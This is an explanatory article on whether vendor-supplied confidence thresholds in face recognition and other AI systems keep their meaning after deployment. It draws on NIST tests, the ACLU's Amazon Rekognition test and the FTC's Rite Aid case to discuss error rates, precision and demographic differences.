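# Whether Vendor Confidence Thresholds Keep Their Meaning After Deployment

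## What a confidence score measures and what a threshold promises

A confidence score is a number that an AI system attaches to an output to indicate how far to trust it. Face recognition software returns one for each possible match, hospital software for each patient it assesses, and some language-model products for an answer or a verdict on a piece of text. A threshold is the score above which the system, or the policy around it, triggers an action, such as alerting a police officer, paging a nurse, or blocking a message. Below the threshold, nothing happens or a person takes over the case.

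In face recognition, the system's owner sets the threshold, often on the provider's recommendation, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The recommendation usually rests on the provider's own test data. A deployment shift is any difference between the data used to set a threshold and the data it is later applied to. How much damage a shift does depends on what the score measured and what people took the threshold to guarantee. Face search is a good first example because its steps are simple and government laboratories have measured them for years.

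### From photograph to candidate list

A face search compares a probe image, the photograph of the person in question, with a reference database of stored photographs. In live camera searches, police call the database a watchlist. The National Academies describe the software as three parts that run in sequence. A detector finds the face, straightens it and shrinks it to a small square, sometimes only 112 pixels on a side. A neural network then turns the pixels into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network to give photographs of the same person templates that are close together and photographs of different people templates that are far apart. Finally, a comparator measures the distance between the probe's template and a stored one, for instance as the angle between two vectors, and converts it into a similarity score, which is higher when the two are more alike.

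Most search software repeats the comparison for every entry in the database and sorts the results. Entries that score above the threshold form the candidate list, which may be empty. Criminal investigators commonly run the search without a threshold. The software then returns the most similar faces, in a number set by policy, whether or not the person is in the database, and a human reviewer decides whether any of them match.

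A similarity score is not a probability, even when it runs from 0 to 1. Each developer picks its own scale, and no standard governs the choice. The National Academies list scales of 0 to 1, 0 to 100, 0 to 19,000, 2 to 3, and 0.6 to 0.9. A high score suggests that both photographs show the same person, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean they show two people, because an out-of-focus camera can also lower the score.

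A threshold's numerical value means little on its own. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) test of face search for boarding aircraft, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) set each algorithm's threshold so that 3 in 10,000 searches for people who were not in the database would wrongly return somebody. The threshold that met this target was 0.36 for one algorithm and 656,175 for another.

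They ran 126,838 searches against each of 567 databases for people who were not in them, ranked the top scores from all those searches, and took the 21,575th highest, the score that 0.03% of the searches reached. A threshold is therefore the score at a chosen rank in a set of test results, and different photographs would put a different score at that rank. Grother and colleagues call the setting of thresholds imprecise for this reason, since the error rate often depends on demographics and image quality.

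### Scores meant as probabilities

A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, typically produces a score of another kind. Its network computes one raw number per category, then rescales these numbers so that they are all positive and add up to one. A language model does the same over the possible next pieces of text, and a user can also ask it to state its confidence as a percentage. In both cases the score is meant as a probability that the answer is right. Rescaling gives the numbers the form of probabilities, but it does not ensure that they match how often the system is right.

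This match is called calibration. In a calibrated system, about 80% of the answers given at 0.8 are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a tester sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 0.9, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers at 0.6, of which 24 are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

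A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a threshold will be useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 0.7 to every answer has an ECE of zero, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Still, calibration gives a threshold a meaning that a threshold on similarity scores lacks. If a system is calibrated and the policy accepts only answers scored 0.8 or above, at least about 80% of the accepted answers should be right on data like the test data.

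### Four rates with different denominators

Since a similarity score has no such meaning, face recognition testers describe a threshold by the errors it produces. They distinguish a mated search, for a person who is in the reference database, from a non-mated search, for a person who is not. The terms below follow NIST's usage and the glossary in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test report from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The exception is precision, which is the general statistical term.

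- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold.
- The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of mated searches that return the right person above the threshold.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.

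FMR is calculated over pairs of photographs, FPIR and TPIR over searches, and precision over alerts. One non-mated search of a database with 10,000 entries involves 10,000 comparisons, and most such searches produce no alert if the threshold is set well. A system can therefore have a tiny FMR but a large FPIR, or a tiny FPIR but poor precision. Investigators' searches with no threshold have an FPIR of 100% because they always return somebody.

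People tend to assume that a threshold guarantees one of three things. Some take it to fix an error rate, such as one false alarm per thousand searches. People who receive the alerts are more likely to think it fixes the chance that an alert is right. A regulator or a member of the public may assume that applying the same number to everybody treats every group equally. Any one of these assumptions can be true of a threshold while the other two are false.

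### The error rate and the size of the database

Take an algorithm with an FMR of one in a million. A non-mated search comes back empty only if every comparison falls below the threshold. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of that is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself once for each of the N stored images, so

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N.

With 1,800 references this comes to about 0.18%. With 180,000 it comes to 16.5%, or roughly one search in six. The algorithm, the threshold and the FMR are the same in both cases. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a 2022 technical note, gives the formula along with a shortcut, N × FMR, which works while the product is small. (Here the shortcut gives 18% for the larger database, already a little high.)

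Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, applied this kind of scaling to NEC's NeoFace, the live system of two British police forces. Volunteers walked past the police cameras about 4,000 times, and the testers later ran the video through the software, which searched a database of about 178,000 images that did not include the volunteers. At the default threshold of 0.6, between 0.25% and 0.30% of the passes set off a false alert, depending on the face-detection settings. Scaling that rate in proportion to watchlist size gives about 1 in 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000 and 1 in 60,000 for a watchlist of 1,000. Only seven volunteers produced false alerts at that threshold, so these estimates are based on very few faces. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) was 89% at both watchlist sizes.

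One rate moves so much and the other hardly at all because a bigger database holds more strangers, and so more chances of a lookalike, while the right person's stored photograph is as similar to the probe as before. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites work by Pangelinan and colleagues showing that as the database grows, the non-mated scores shift upwards and the mated scores stay largely where they were.

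The formula has known exceptions. Comparisons are not fully independent, because some faces are prone to false matches. Identical twins, who make up about 0.4% of US births, are the extreme case. Several false matches in one search count as a single false positive, so this clustering lowers the FPIR below the formula's figure and concentrates the errors on particular people. A significant minority of algorithms also do not search by making separate comparisons. Grother and colleagues name products from NEC and Idemia that adjust their scores to the size of the database to keep the FPIR roughly constant. An operator needs to know which kind of product it has bought and can't tell from the threshold alone.

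With ordinary algorithms, the owner of a growing database has to raise the threshold to keep the rate of false alarms steady. The National Academies point out that the increase is usually small, because the highest score among strangers grows slowly with their number, much as the tallest person among 10,000 is only somewhat taller than the tallest among 1,000. But a higher threshold also misses more true matches, and how many more varies enormously between algorithms. Grother and colleagues went from 420 enrolled travellers to 42,000 and reset the thresholds to hold the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at 3 in 10,000. One of the best algorithms went from missing 0.13% of travellers to missing 0.61%, while one of the worst went from 2% to 32%.

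### The chance that an alert is right

Even when the error rates are fixed, the share of alerts that are wrong depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist. If 100,000 people walk past a live system with a TPIR of 90% and an FPIR of 0.1%, and 10 of them are on the watchlist, the system produces about 9 correct alerts and 100 wrong ones. If 1,000 are on the watchlist, it produces about 900 correct alerts and 99 wrong ones. An officer who stops people because of an alert is wrong about eleven times in twelve in the first crowd and one time in ten in the second.

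A higher proportion of true cases can also offset a worse error rate. In a third crowd, where true cases are even more common and the error rate is ten times higher, precision barely changes.

| Listed people among 100,000 | TPIR | FPIR | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |

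So an operator who checks only how often alerts are right could miss a tenfold rise in false alarms. Checking only the false alarm rate, the operator could fail to notice that most alerts are now wrong.

Published figures often give only one of the two rates, and readers can easily mistake it for the other. A 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science office, gives both for the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25. At a threshold of 0.6, 2,067 of 2,077 alerts were right, and the false positive rate was 0.0003%. Both figures reflect the same ten wrong alerts. Those ten were about 0.5% of all alerts, and the 0.0003% rate implies that the cameras scanned something over three million faces. Precision was high in large part because about two thousand alerts were right. If the same cameras had stood where only 20 listed people passed and set off alerts, ten false alerts would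 have made one alert in three wrong, at almost exactly the same false positive rate.

A score meant as a probability depends on how common real cases were in the test data. A calibrated score of 0.8 means the odds are 4 to 1 that a case is real. If the overall odds of a real case are ten times lower where the system is used and nothing else changes, the odds at that score fall to 0.4 to 1, and only about 29% of the cases that score 0.8 are real. Statisticians call a change in frequency alone "label shift", and anyone who can learn the new frequency can apply a known correction.

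### One number for everybody

An overall error rate is an average, so it can hide large differences between groups. Suppose half the people searched belong to a group with an FPIR of 0.02% and half to a group with an FPIR of 0.18%. The system meets its target of 0.1% exactly, but people in the second group set off false alarms nine times as often. Grother and colleagues report differences of this order, with the rate at a single setting commonly ten times higher for Asian women than for European men. Overall calibration can also hide differences between groups. If a model gives 0.8 to fifty answers in one language and gets 90% of them right, and gives 0.8 to fifty in another and gets 70% right, it is perfectly calibrated over the hundred.

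NIST's note shows why an algorithm that is equally accurate for every group can still produce unequal error rates in a search. It extends the formula to groups by giving each pair of groups its own false match rate (FMR) and counting the stored images from each group. Suppose that people are mistaken only for members of their own group, and that the FMR within every group is one in a million. If a database holds 90,000 images from one group and 10,000 from another, an innocent person from the first has an FPIR of about 8.6% and an innocent person from the second about 1%. The difference comes entirely from how many images of each group the database holds. The number of people wrongly flagged also depends on how often the police search for members of each group.

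Equal error rates would not settle the matter either, because they don't guarantee equal precision. If the first two crowds in the table were two communities under the same cameras, their error rates would be identical, but an alert would be right 8% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Raising the threshold for the first community would make its alerts more precise, but the error rates would then differ. Unless true cases are equally common in both communities or the system makes no false alarms, somebody has to decide whether equal error rates or equal precision matters more.

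Equal treatment also does not guarantee the other two promises, because a system can get worse for every group at the same rate and still be fair in the narrow sense.

### Kinds of deployment shift

Six kinds of shift recur in the record of deployed and tested systems. Each threatens the promises in its own way.

- Group: the people a system meets differ from the people in the test. The overall error rate moves if the mix changes, and a group that was rare in the test may have had a bad rate all along without affecting the average.
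- Image quality: blur, poor light and low resolution usually pull mated scores down, so that the system misses people. The National Academies note that very poor photographs can also produce spuriously high scores between strangers. The National Physical Laboratory warns that operators may have to tune the threshold to the images they actually have.
- Database size: more references mean more false alarms at the same threshold, unless the software compensates.
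- Frequency of true cases: precision changes even if every error rate stays put.
- Task: the provider tested one kind of question and the customer asks another. This matters most for language models, where one product may handle contracts in the morning and chemistry in the afternoon, and where there may be no test data at all for the new use.
- Software version: an update can change the scale of the scores. In the tests by Grother and colleagues, the threshold that met the target for Rank One's algorithm was 0.984 in the version of June 2020 and 0.688 in the version of November 2020. These were prototypes that may never have reached customers, but a customer who made such an update and left the setting at 0.984 would have had a far stricter system without touching the threshold.

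The shifts rarely happen one at a time. When a police force moves a face recognition system from a trial to a shopping street, the crowd, the light, the watchlist and the share of wanted people all change at once, and comparing alert counts before and after the move can't separate their effects.

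## Amazon Rekognition and Rite Aid: who chooses the threshold

Rekognition is image-analysis software that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, has rented out over the internet since late 2016. Customers upload their own reference photographs and search them. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was an early customer. An analyst there moved 300,000 arrest photographs into Amazon's cloud within days of the launch, according to Route Fifty's *How One Law Enforcement Agency Is Using Facial Recognition to Identify Suspects* (2017).

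Published accounts of that office's threshold differ. In June 2017, Route Fifty (2017) reported that the service matched suspects "with no less than 80 percent accuracy", which seems to misread Amazon's default threshold of 80% as an accuracy rate. A how-to post that Amazon and the sheriff's office wrote together that month used 85%. By November, Route Fifty was describing a list of up to five faces with similarity above 50%. A spokesperson later told Gizmodo that the office did not set a threshold.

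### Twenty-eight false matches

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition at its default match setting of 80%. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that the testers searched 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs for each of the 535 members of Congress. The software matched 28 members to photographs of other people. According to the ACLU, the test cost $12.33 and an independent expert verified it.

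An Amazon spokesperson replied that an 80% confidence threshold was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals, or other social media use cases", but that Amazon guided police to use at least 95%, as quoted in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems*. The next day Matt Wood, a machine learning manager at AWS, gave 99% as the figure for police. GeekWire reported that Amazon had searched for the members of Congress in a database of 850,000 faces at that setting and found no misidentifications.

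Wood compared the threshold to an oven's temperature setting and said that a burnt pizza is no reason to throw the oven away. The same software sorts family photographs and searches for suspects. A wrong match does little harm in a photo album but a great deal in a police search, so no single setting suits both, and only the customer knows how it will use the software. Amazon also advised police to treat a match as one input among others. Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's face recognition tests, agreed with Amazon on the main point. He told Route Fifty that the end user must always set the threshold, and that he didn't think anybody would call the ACLU's setting appropriate. But he added that a threshold near zero can suit an investigation in which staff have time to review every candidate.

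The ACLU's best argument is that Rekognition gave new customers the same default threshold for every use, and Amazon made no effort to ask what the use was. The ACLU also pointed out that Amazon's website showed 80% in an example of "Face-Based User Verification", which involves identifying people rather than objects such as hot dogs. The post with the sheriff's office used 85% for a search of arrest photographs, the same kind of search the ACLU had run. ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* cites that 85% alongside the company's move from 80% to 95% to 99% within 48 hours. Wood wrote that Amazon's documentation already recommended 99%, but a customer could run a search without reading that advice, and the worked examples used lower thresholds.

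Amazon correctly objected that the ACLU's threshold was poorly suited to police work, but Amazon had taught customers to choose that threshold, as the ACLU argued. The practice of Amazon's showcase customer, Washington County, supports the ACLU's point. Deputies there got five candidates for every search, however low the scores, and did not see the scores, according to Washington Post reporting summarised by Business Insider. *About-Face*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), adds that Amazon had privately encouraged police clients to use lower thresholds for investigative work while publicly recommending high ones.

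By Grother's reasoning, a candidate list with no threshold can still be a sensible design. The safeguard is then the person who reviews the list, and a recommended 99% threshold has no effect. But *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the software's errors occur in hard cases, which human reviewers may be unable to correct.

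### What the two tests measured

If none of the 535 members was in the arrest database, 28 false matches amount to an FPIR of 5.2%. Over about 13.4 million comparisons, that is a false match rate of roughly two in a million. The 80% threshold therefore meant neither a 20% error rate nor an 80% chance that a match was right, since all 28 matches were wrong. When none of the people scanned are in the database, every match is wrong at any threshold, including 99%.

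The ACLU ran no mated searches, so its test can't show how many real suspects Rekognition would have found at 80% or lost at 99%. Its evidence on race is suggestive but rough. People of colour made up 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches. That means about 11 of 107 members of colour were falsely matched (10%), compared with 17 of the other 428 members (4%). Wood objected that the arrest database may have skewed the results, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*. The objection is fair, because the make-up of a database can produce unequal error rates by itself. Separating that effect from the algorithm's own requires controlled tests such as NIST's.

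Amazon's rerun changed both the threshold and the database. At the ACLU's false match rate, a search of 850,000 faces would have falsely matched about 84% of the members, or some 450 people. Amazon's result of zero is good evidence that 99% is a far stricter setting, provided that Rekognition compares images one by one and that the two databases were similarly hard. Outsiders could not check the second condition because Amazon did not identify its database. Amazon also did not report a result at 80% on the same faces, or how many true matches a 99% setting would miss. The number of missed matches matters because any system can avoid false matches if its threshold is high enough to reject almost everything.

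By the usual statistical rule, zero false matches in 535 searches is compatible with a true FPIR of up to about 0.56%. At that rate, 100,000 people walking past a camera linked to the same database would set off about 560 false alerts. The rerun showed that a 99% threshold was much better than 80% for this purpose, but it did not show that 99% was good enough for live police use.

The ACLU repeated its test in 2019 with California's state legislators, using the same default threshold of 80% and again 25,000 arrest photographs. Biometric Update's *ACLU calls out Amazon biometrics in fight to ban facial recognition* reported that Rekognition falsely matched 26 of 120 legislators. That is 22%, four times the rate for Congress, so a customer who expected a false match in one search in twenty, based on the first test, would have been badly wrong about the second. Different portraits, different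 arrest photographs or an updated algorithm could each account for the rise.

### Amazon's documentation today

The default match threshold is still 80%. According to AWS's *SearchFacesByImage*, a reference page for programmers, that threshold applies unless the customer enters another number, and a filter for poor-quality faces stays off unless the customer turns it on. AWS's *FaceSearchSettings* gives the same default for live video, where the service raises any lower number to 80%.

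AWS has become much more explicit about the customer's role in choosing a threshold, though. Its "service card" for the October 2024 release, a public guide to the product's uses and limits, tells customers to collect representative pairs of images, label each as a match or a non-match, and try different thresholds until they are satisfied with the results. AWS also suggests retesting periodically, since changes to the images or the service may affect the scores. The card's example thresholds are 95 for identity checks and 80 for finding people in photo and video collections. It also notes that AWS has imposed a moratorium on police use of face matching in criminal investigations, the use at the centre of the 2018 dispute.

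The card includes a test by iBeta, an accredited laboratory, on sharp and well-lit identity photographs. At a threshold of 95, Rekognition rejected at least 99.99988% of the pairs showing different people in each of six groups defined by skin tone and gender, so about 1.2 pairs in a million passed wrongly in the worst group. That rate is excellent for checking one face against one document. If it held in a search of 25,000 photographs, about 3% of searches for people not among them would still return a false match.

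Amazon's explanation of the score is still confusing. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* describes it as a measure of "how likely two faces in an image are the same person", which would make it a probability. The page then explains a score of 95% as "95% similarity" and warns that even 99% does not guarantee a match. It also recommends a 99% threshold where accuracy matters, which a reader could easily take to mean one error in a hundred matches. The score can't determine what share of matches are wrong, because that also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd, and Rekognition computes the score from the two faces alone.

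### Rite Aid's match alerts

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in its shops to spot people it suspected of theft or other crimes. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued the company in December 2023. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Alder reported in the HIPAA Journal that the company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with them and that they concerned a pilot programme in a limited number of stores. What follows is therefore the FTC's account, although much of it rests on Rite Aid's own records.

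Rite Aid's software compared camera images of everyone who entered with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people. When a score passed the threshold, which Rite Aid had chosen "in consultation with its vendors", the software sent an alert to employees' phones. The FTC's complaint (2023) does not give the threshold or the evidence behind it. The alert showed the two photographs and an instruction, but generally no score, so a match just above the threshold looked the same as a very strong one. The most common instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. Employees were supposed to act only if they believed the match was correct, but Rite Aid had never trained them to compare faces.

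Rite Aid bought face recognition from two vendors in turn, and neither promised accuracy. The first stated in its contract that it made no "representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability" of the product's face recognition and was not responsible for any misidentification. The second attached a notice to its alerts that described each as a "PROBABLE match" and advised discretion. According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not ask either vendor for test results or measure false alerts during its own pilot.

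The first vendor warned Rite Aid that an enrolment (a watchlist entry) was "not useful" without good photographs. Rite Aid wrote quality rules and then regularly broke them. Its staff, who were trained to "push for as many enrollments as possible", enrolled stills from security cameras, phone pictures and photographs of video monitors. An employee told a vendor that most of the images from the face recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many of the incidents happened at night. Single entries caused large numbers of alerts. One image from a shop in the Bronx set off more than 1,000 in about ten weeks, nearly 5% of the chain's total for the period, and over 99% of them were in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match".

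Sharing the watchlist across the country made this worse. The longer list raised the number of false alerts, and a person enrolled in New York was unlikely to be the one walking into a shop in California. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the system produced more than 5,000 alerts in stores over 100 miles from the store that had enrolled the person.

The alerts also differed between stores. About 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low scores than alerts in mainly white areas, and low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. The FTC does not give the size of these differences or a false positive rate for each group. Still, the pattern was visible in scores the system already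 produced, and Rite Aid did not change its policies in response. In one case, employees called the police on a Black woman after an alert matched her to an image they described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

Rite Aid could not have calculated the precision of its alerts. Its first system had no way to record whether an alert was correct. Its second system did, but employees left about two thirds of alerts unresolved.

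### Who validates the threshold

In both cases the information needed to check the threshold was split between the vendor and the customer. The vendor knows how its algorithm scores pairs of test photographs, but not the customer's cameras, crowd or watchlist. The customer has all three, but usually has no labelled pairs and no experience of measuring error rates. A vendor can reasonably say that validation is the customer's job, as Amazon does and as Rite Aid's vendors did by disclaiming accuracy. But the customer may assume that a company selling face recognition has already tested the threshold it supplies. As a result, the threshold may never be validated for the place where it is used, because each party believes the other has done it.

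Wood proposed that governments specify the confidence level that police must meet. AWS later included 99% in its suggestions for legislation. A legal minimum would stop a police force from lowering its threshold to a convenient default, but every algorithm has its own scale, so a requirement of 99 would be strict for one product, lax for another and meaningless for a third.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops or online for five years and requires it to delete the photographs and any algorithms derived from them. The order sets no threshold. If Rite Aid uses another biometric surveillance system, or returns to face recognition after the ban, it must test the system before deployment and at least once a year, under conditions that materially replicate actual use. The tests must measure how often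 outputs are wrong and whether the error rate differs by race, sex, age or disability. Rite Aid must also record whether each output was accurate, and its contracts must require vendors to supply the information it needs for its risk assessment. It may not deploy or keep using a system without sound scientific evidence that outputs are "likely to be accurate". That wording is closer to requiring high precision than a low false positive rate.

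The order makes the customer responsible for validation and gives it a right to the vendor's evidence. This closes the gap on paper, but the testing takes a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that an FPIR is below 0.1%, a shop would need about 3,000 non-mated searches with no false alerts, and about 3,000 more for each group it wanted to check separately. Repeated passes by the same few volunteers would not count as independent searches.

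## NIST's tests: one threshold applied to different groups

Few shops or police forces can run thousands of test searches for each group of people they might meet, but NIST can because it holds millions of government photographs. Developers from around the world send it face recognition algorithms, mostly prototypes. NIST doesn't train or adjust them. It runs each one on photographs the developer has never seen and records the similarity scores.

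### Holding the threshold still

Most deployed systems apply one threshold to everybody, because they usually cannot adjust it according to who is in the photograph. NIST therefore sets a threshold for each algorithm using one set of people, then counts the errors that the same threshold produces on photographs of other people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, criticised academic studies for not applying the same threshold to every group. A study might report how many true matches an algorithm misses when every group has a false positive rate of 0.1%. This means giving each group its own threshold, so the results cannot show how false positive rates would differ between groups under a single threshold.

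NIST runs two kinds of test. One-to-one tests compare two photographs, as a passport gate does, and measure the false match rate (FMR). One-to-many tests search a database and measure the false positive identification rate (FPIR).

An annex to the 2019 study, NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), describes how NIST tested searches. In one trial, the database held arrest photographs of 800,000 Black men and 800,000 white men, all aged 21 to 40. NIST ran 100,000 non-mated searches for each group. It chose thresholds that produced FPIRs between 0.03% and 30% for white men, and it calls the choice of white men arbitrary. The groups were equal in size, so an imbalance between them could not skew the result. Amazon's Matt Wood suspected that the database's make-up had skewed the ACLU's test.

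The annex also shows that small changes in the threshold can greatly change the error rate. For an algorithm called Camvi-1, the FPIR for white men was 0.03% at a threshold of 0.848, 0.3% at 0.818, 3% at 0.785 and 30% at 0.733. If strangers in another group scored 0.03 higher than white men did, that group would have about ten times as many false positives at the same threshold.

### The 2019 study

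Grother and colleagues tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from four US government collections: arrest photographs, portraits of applicants for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers at border crossings. The first three collections mostly met official standards for portraits, but the border pictures did not because officers had little time and no control over the surroundings.

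Only the arrest photographs came with race labels. For the other collections, the testers used country of birth as a stand-in for race and kept to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. One set of cross-country tests involved about 195 billion comparisons for each algorithm. For these tests, NIST used the threshold that had produced an FMR of 0.003% in a separate experiment on arrest photographs.

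False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. In the application portraits, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In the arrest photographs, they were highest for American Indians and also elevated for African Americans and Asians. Women's rates were typically two to five times men's, and the elderly and children had more false positives than middle-aged adults.

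Some algorithms developed in China were exceptions, with low false positive rates on East Asian faces that were sometimes lower than on white faces. Grother and colleagues compared averaging results across algorithms to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami, and declined to do it because a customer normally uses only one algorithm.

Differences in false negatives, the true matches that the software misses, were much smaller, usually below a factor of three. Which groups were missed most often also depended on the type of photograph. In arrest photographs, the software missed Asian and American Indian people most often and Black people least often. In the border pictures, it generally missed people born in Africa and the Caribbean more often than others. A customer who had checked for missed matches only on good portraits, such as the arrest photographs, would therefore have expected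 the wrong group to be missed most often at the border.

### Results since 2019

The one-to-one test now covers more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE* (March 2026), which lists Innovatrics and CloudWalk among the developers of the most accurate ones. In a June 2026 presentation, *Face Recognition*, Grother used an algorithm from each company to illustrate how much false match rates still vary.

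NIST tested the algorithm Innovatrics submitted in March 2023 at a threshold with a nominal false match rate of 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. The algorithm falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 with one another in about 1 in 16,000 comparisons. The rate was 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The rate for the Nigerian women was over 200 times the rate for the Polish men and more than 400 times the nominal rate.

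CloudWalk, a Chinese company, submitted its algorithm in December 2020. Grother used it to ask whether the most accurate algorithm is also unbiased. The algorithm is one of several from China with low false match rates on Chinese faces. But its false match rate was about 1 in 150 for women over 65 from one of the six countries he charted.

Some developers report much more even results. Idemia said in 2022 that its Idemia-009 algorithm had near-identical false match rates across groups, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. Paravision, an American developer, says in *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* that it had the lowest worst-case false match rate of any company in NIST's test in June 2023. Both companies summarized NIST's data themselves, and each picked the measure it wanted to advertise.

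NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, describes a search test with eight groups: men and women from Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia. The test uses 858,098 good application portraits to search a database of 727,975 border pictures of about 350,000 people. NIST now sets each threshold to give a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.2% for Eastern European women.

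NIST highlights one system whose false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. If the rate for Eastern European women is 0.2%, those ratios put the other two at roughly 40% and 4%. With another system, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, which keeps every group at or below 0.6%. A customer could set both systems to the same advertised rate and, in searches for East Asian women who were not in the database, get a false alert four times in ten with the first system and less than one time in a hundred with the second.

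Part of the 200-fold difference comes from the database, which holds 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. If people are mistaken only for members of their own group, this imbalance accounts for a factor of about 3.4. The algorithm accounts for the remaining factor of at least 60. Because the database's makeup affects the rates in this table, NIST warns that they do not carry over to other databases.

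### Why strangers score higher in some groups

False positives come from the few pairs of strangers with the highest scores, so a small upward shift in a whole group's scores can multiply the number of false positives. In 2019, Grother and colleagues tested the algorithms as submitted, without investigating the causes of such shifts or relating errors to skin tone or other features. The evidence on causes therefore comes mainly from comparing algorithms, image sets and ways of pairing people.

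The Chinese algorithms are the best evidence that training data matters. If East Asian faces were simply harder to tell apart, every algorithm should struggle with them. But several algorithms from China handle those faces well, and their developers presumably train on more East Asian faces than developers elsewhere do. This is not a controlled experiment, because the companies differ in other ways and NIST did not retrain one algorithm on two sets of faces. NIST nevertheless now attributes the variation to algorithms that developers trained neither on diverse data nor to equalise false positive rates.

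Developers have also had little reason to equalise false positive rates across groups. Grother and colleagues noted that a prime incentive in NIST's tests was to reduce missed matches overall. An algorithm can therefore rank near the top even if its false positive rates are very uneven.

Resemblance within groups also raises the false match rate. At the Innovatrics threshold, Grother reports, young men from Ghana falsely matched one another about once in 1,550 comparisons, while the rate for a Ghanaian paired with a Pole was around one in a million or lower. A Department of Homeland Security study cited by Grother and colleagues found that pairing strangers of the same age, sex and race raised the false positive rate about a hundredfold compared with pairing them at random. A threshold set on random pairs will therefore be too lax for a crowd whose members resemble the people on the watchlist.

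But the rate was about ten times higher among young Ghanaian men than among young Polish men, and resemblance alone doesn't explain that difference. Either the Ghanaians' faces really are more alike, or the network has learned fewer of the features that distinguish them. The Chinese results support the second explanation for East Asian faces, but NIST has not published a comparable reversal for African faces.

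Poor exposure explains missed matches better than false ones. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the web page for its continuing tests, underexposing dark skin, or failing to adjust a camera for very tall or short people, raises the false negative rate. But false positive rates differ between groups even in well-lit frontal portraits. Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology and elsewhere, whom Grother and colleagues also cite, found that African Americans in arrest photographs had more false positives than white people and *fewer* false negatives. Underexposure should have caused more false negatives. The result looks more like an upward shift in African Americans' scores for both matching and non-matching pairs, which would have made the common threshold laxer for them in effect.

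The higher false positive rates among the old and the very young are harder to explain. They appeared across countries, image sets and algorithms, so the developer's location can't be the reason. Training sets may contain few children and old people, or their faces may be less distinctive. Apple suggests the second explanation for children under 13 in a warning about Face ID, which Grother quotes. NIST's published rates can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

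### "Undetectable" differences and tiny rates

The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, responded to the 2019 study by saying that face recognition worked far better across racial groups than the public had been led to believe. The industry had two good arguments: NIST itself had found that differences in false positives were "undetectable" for some very accurate algorithms, and absolute error rates were often tiny.

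The finding of undetectable differences concerned one-to-many search. Grother and colleagues named Idemia and singled out NEC-3, on many measures the most accurate algorithm they had tested. They listed Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks as other developers with stable false positive rates. If a probe gets unusually high scores against many faces in the database, search software can scale those scores down before applying the threshold. A phone or passport gate that compares only two photographs can't do this, so a uniform result across groups in search is weak evidence of one in the same developer's one-to-one product. The correction may work less well when the database contains few people from the probe's group.

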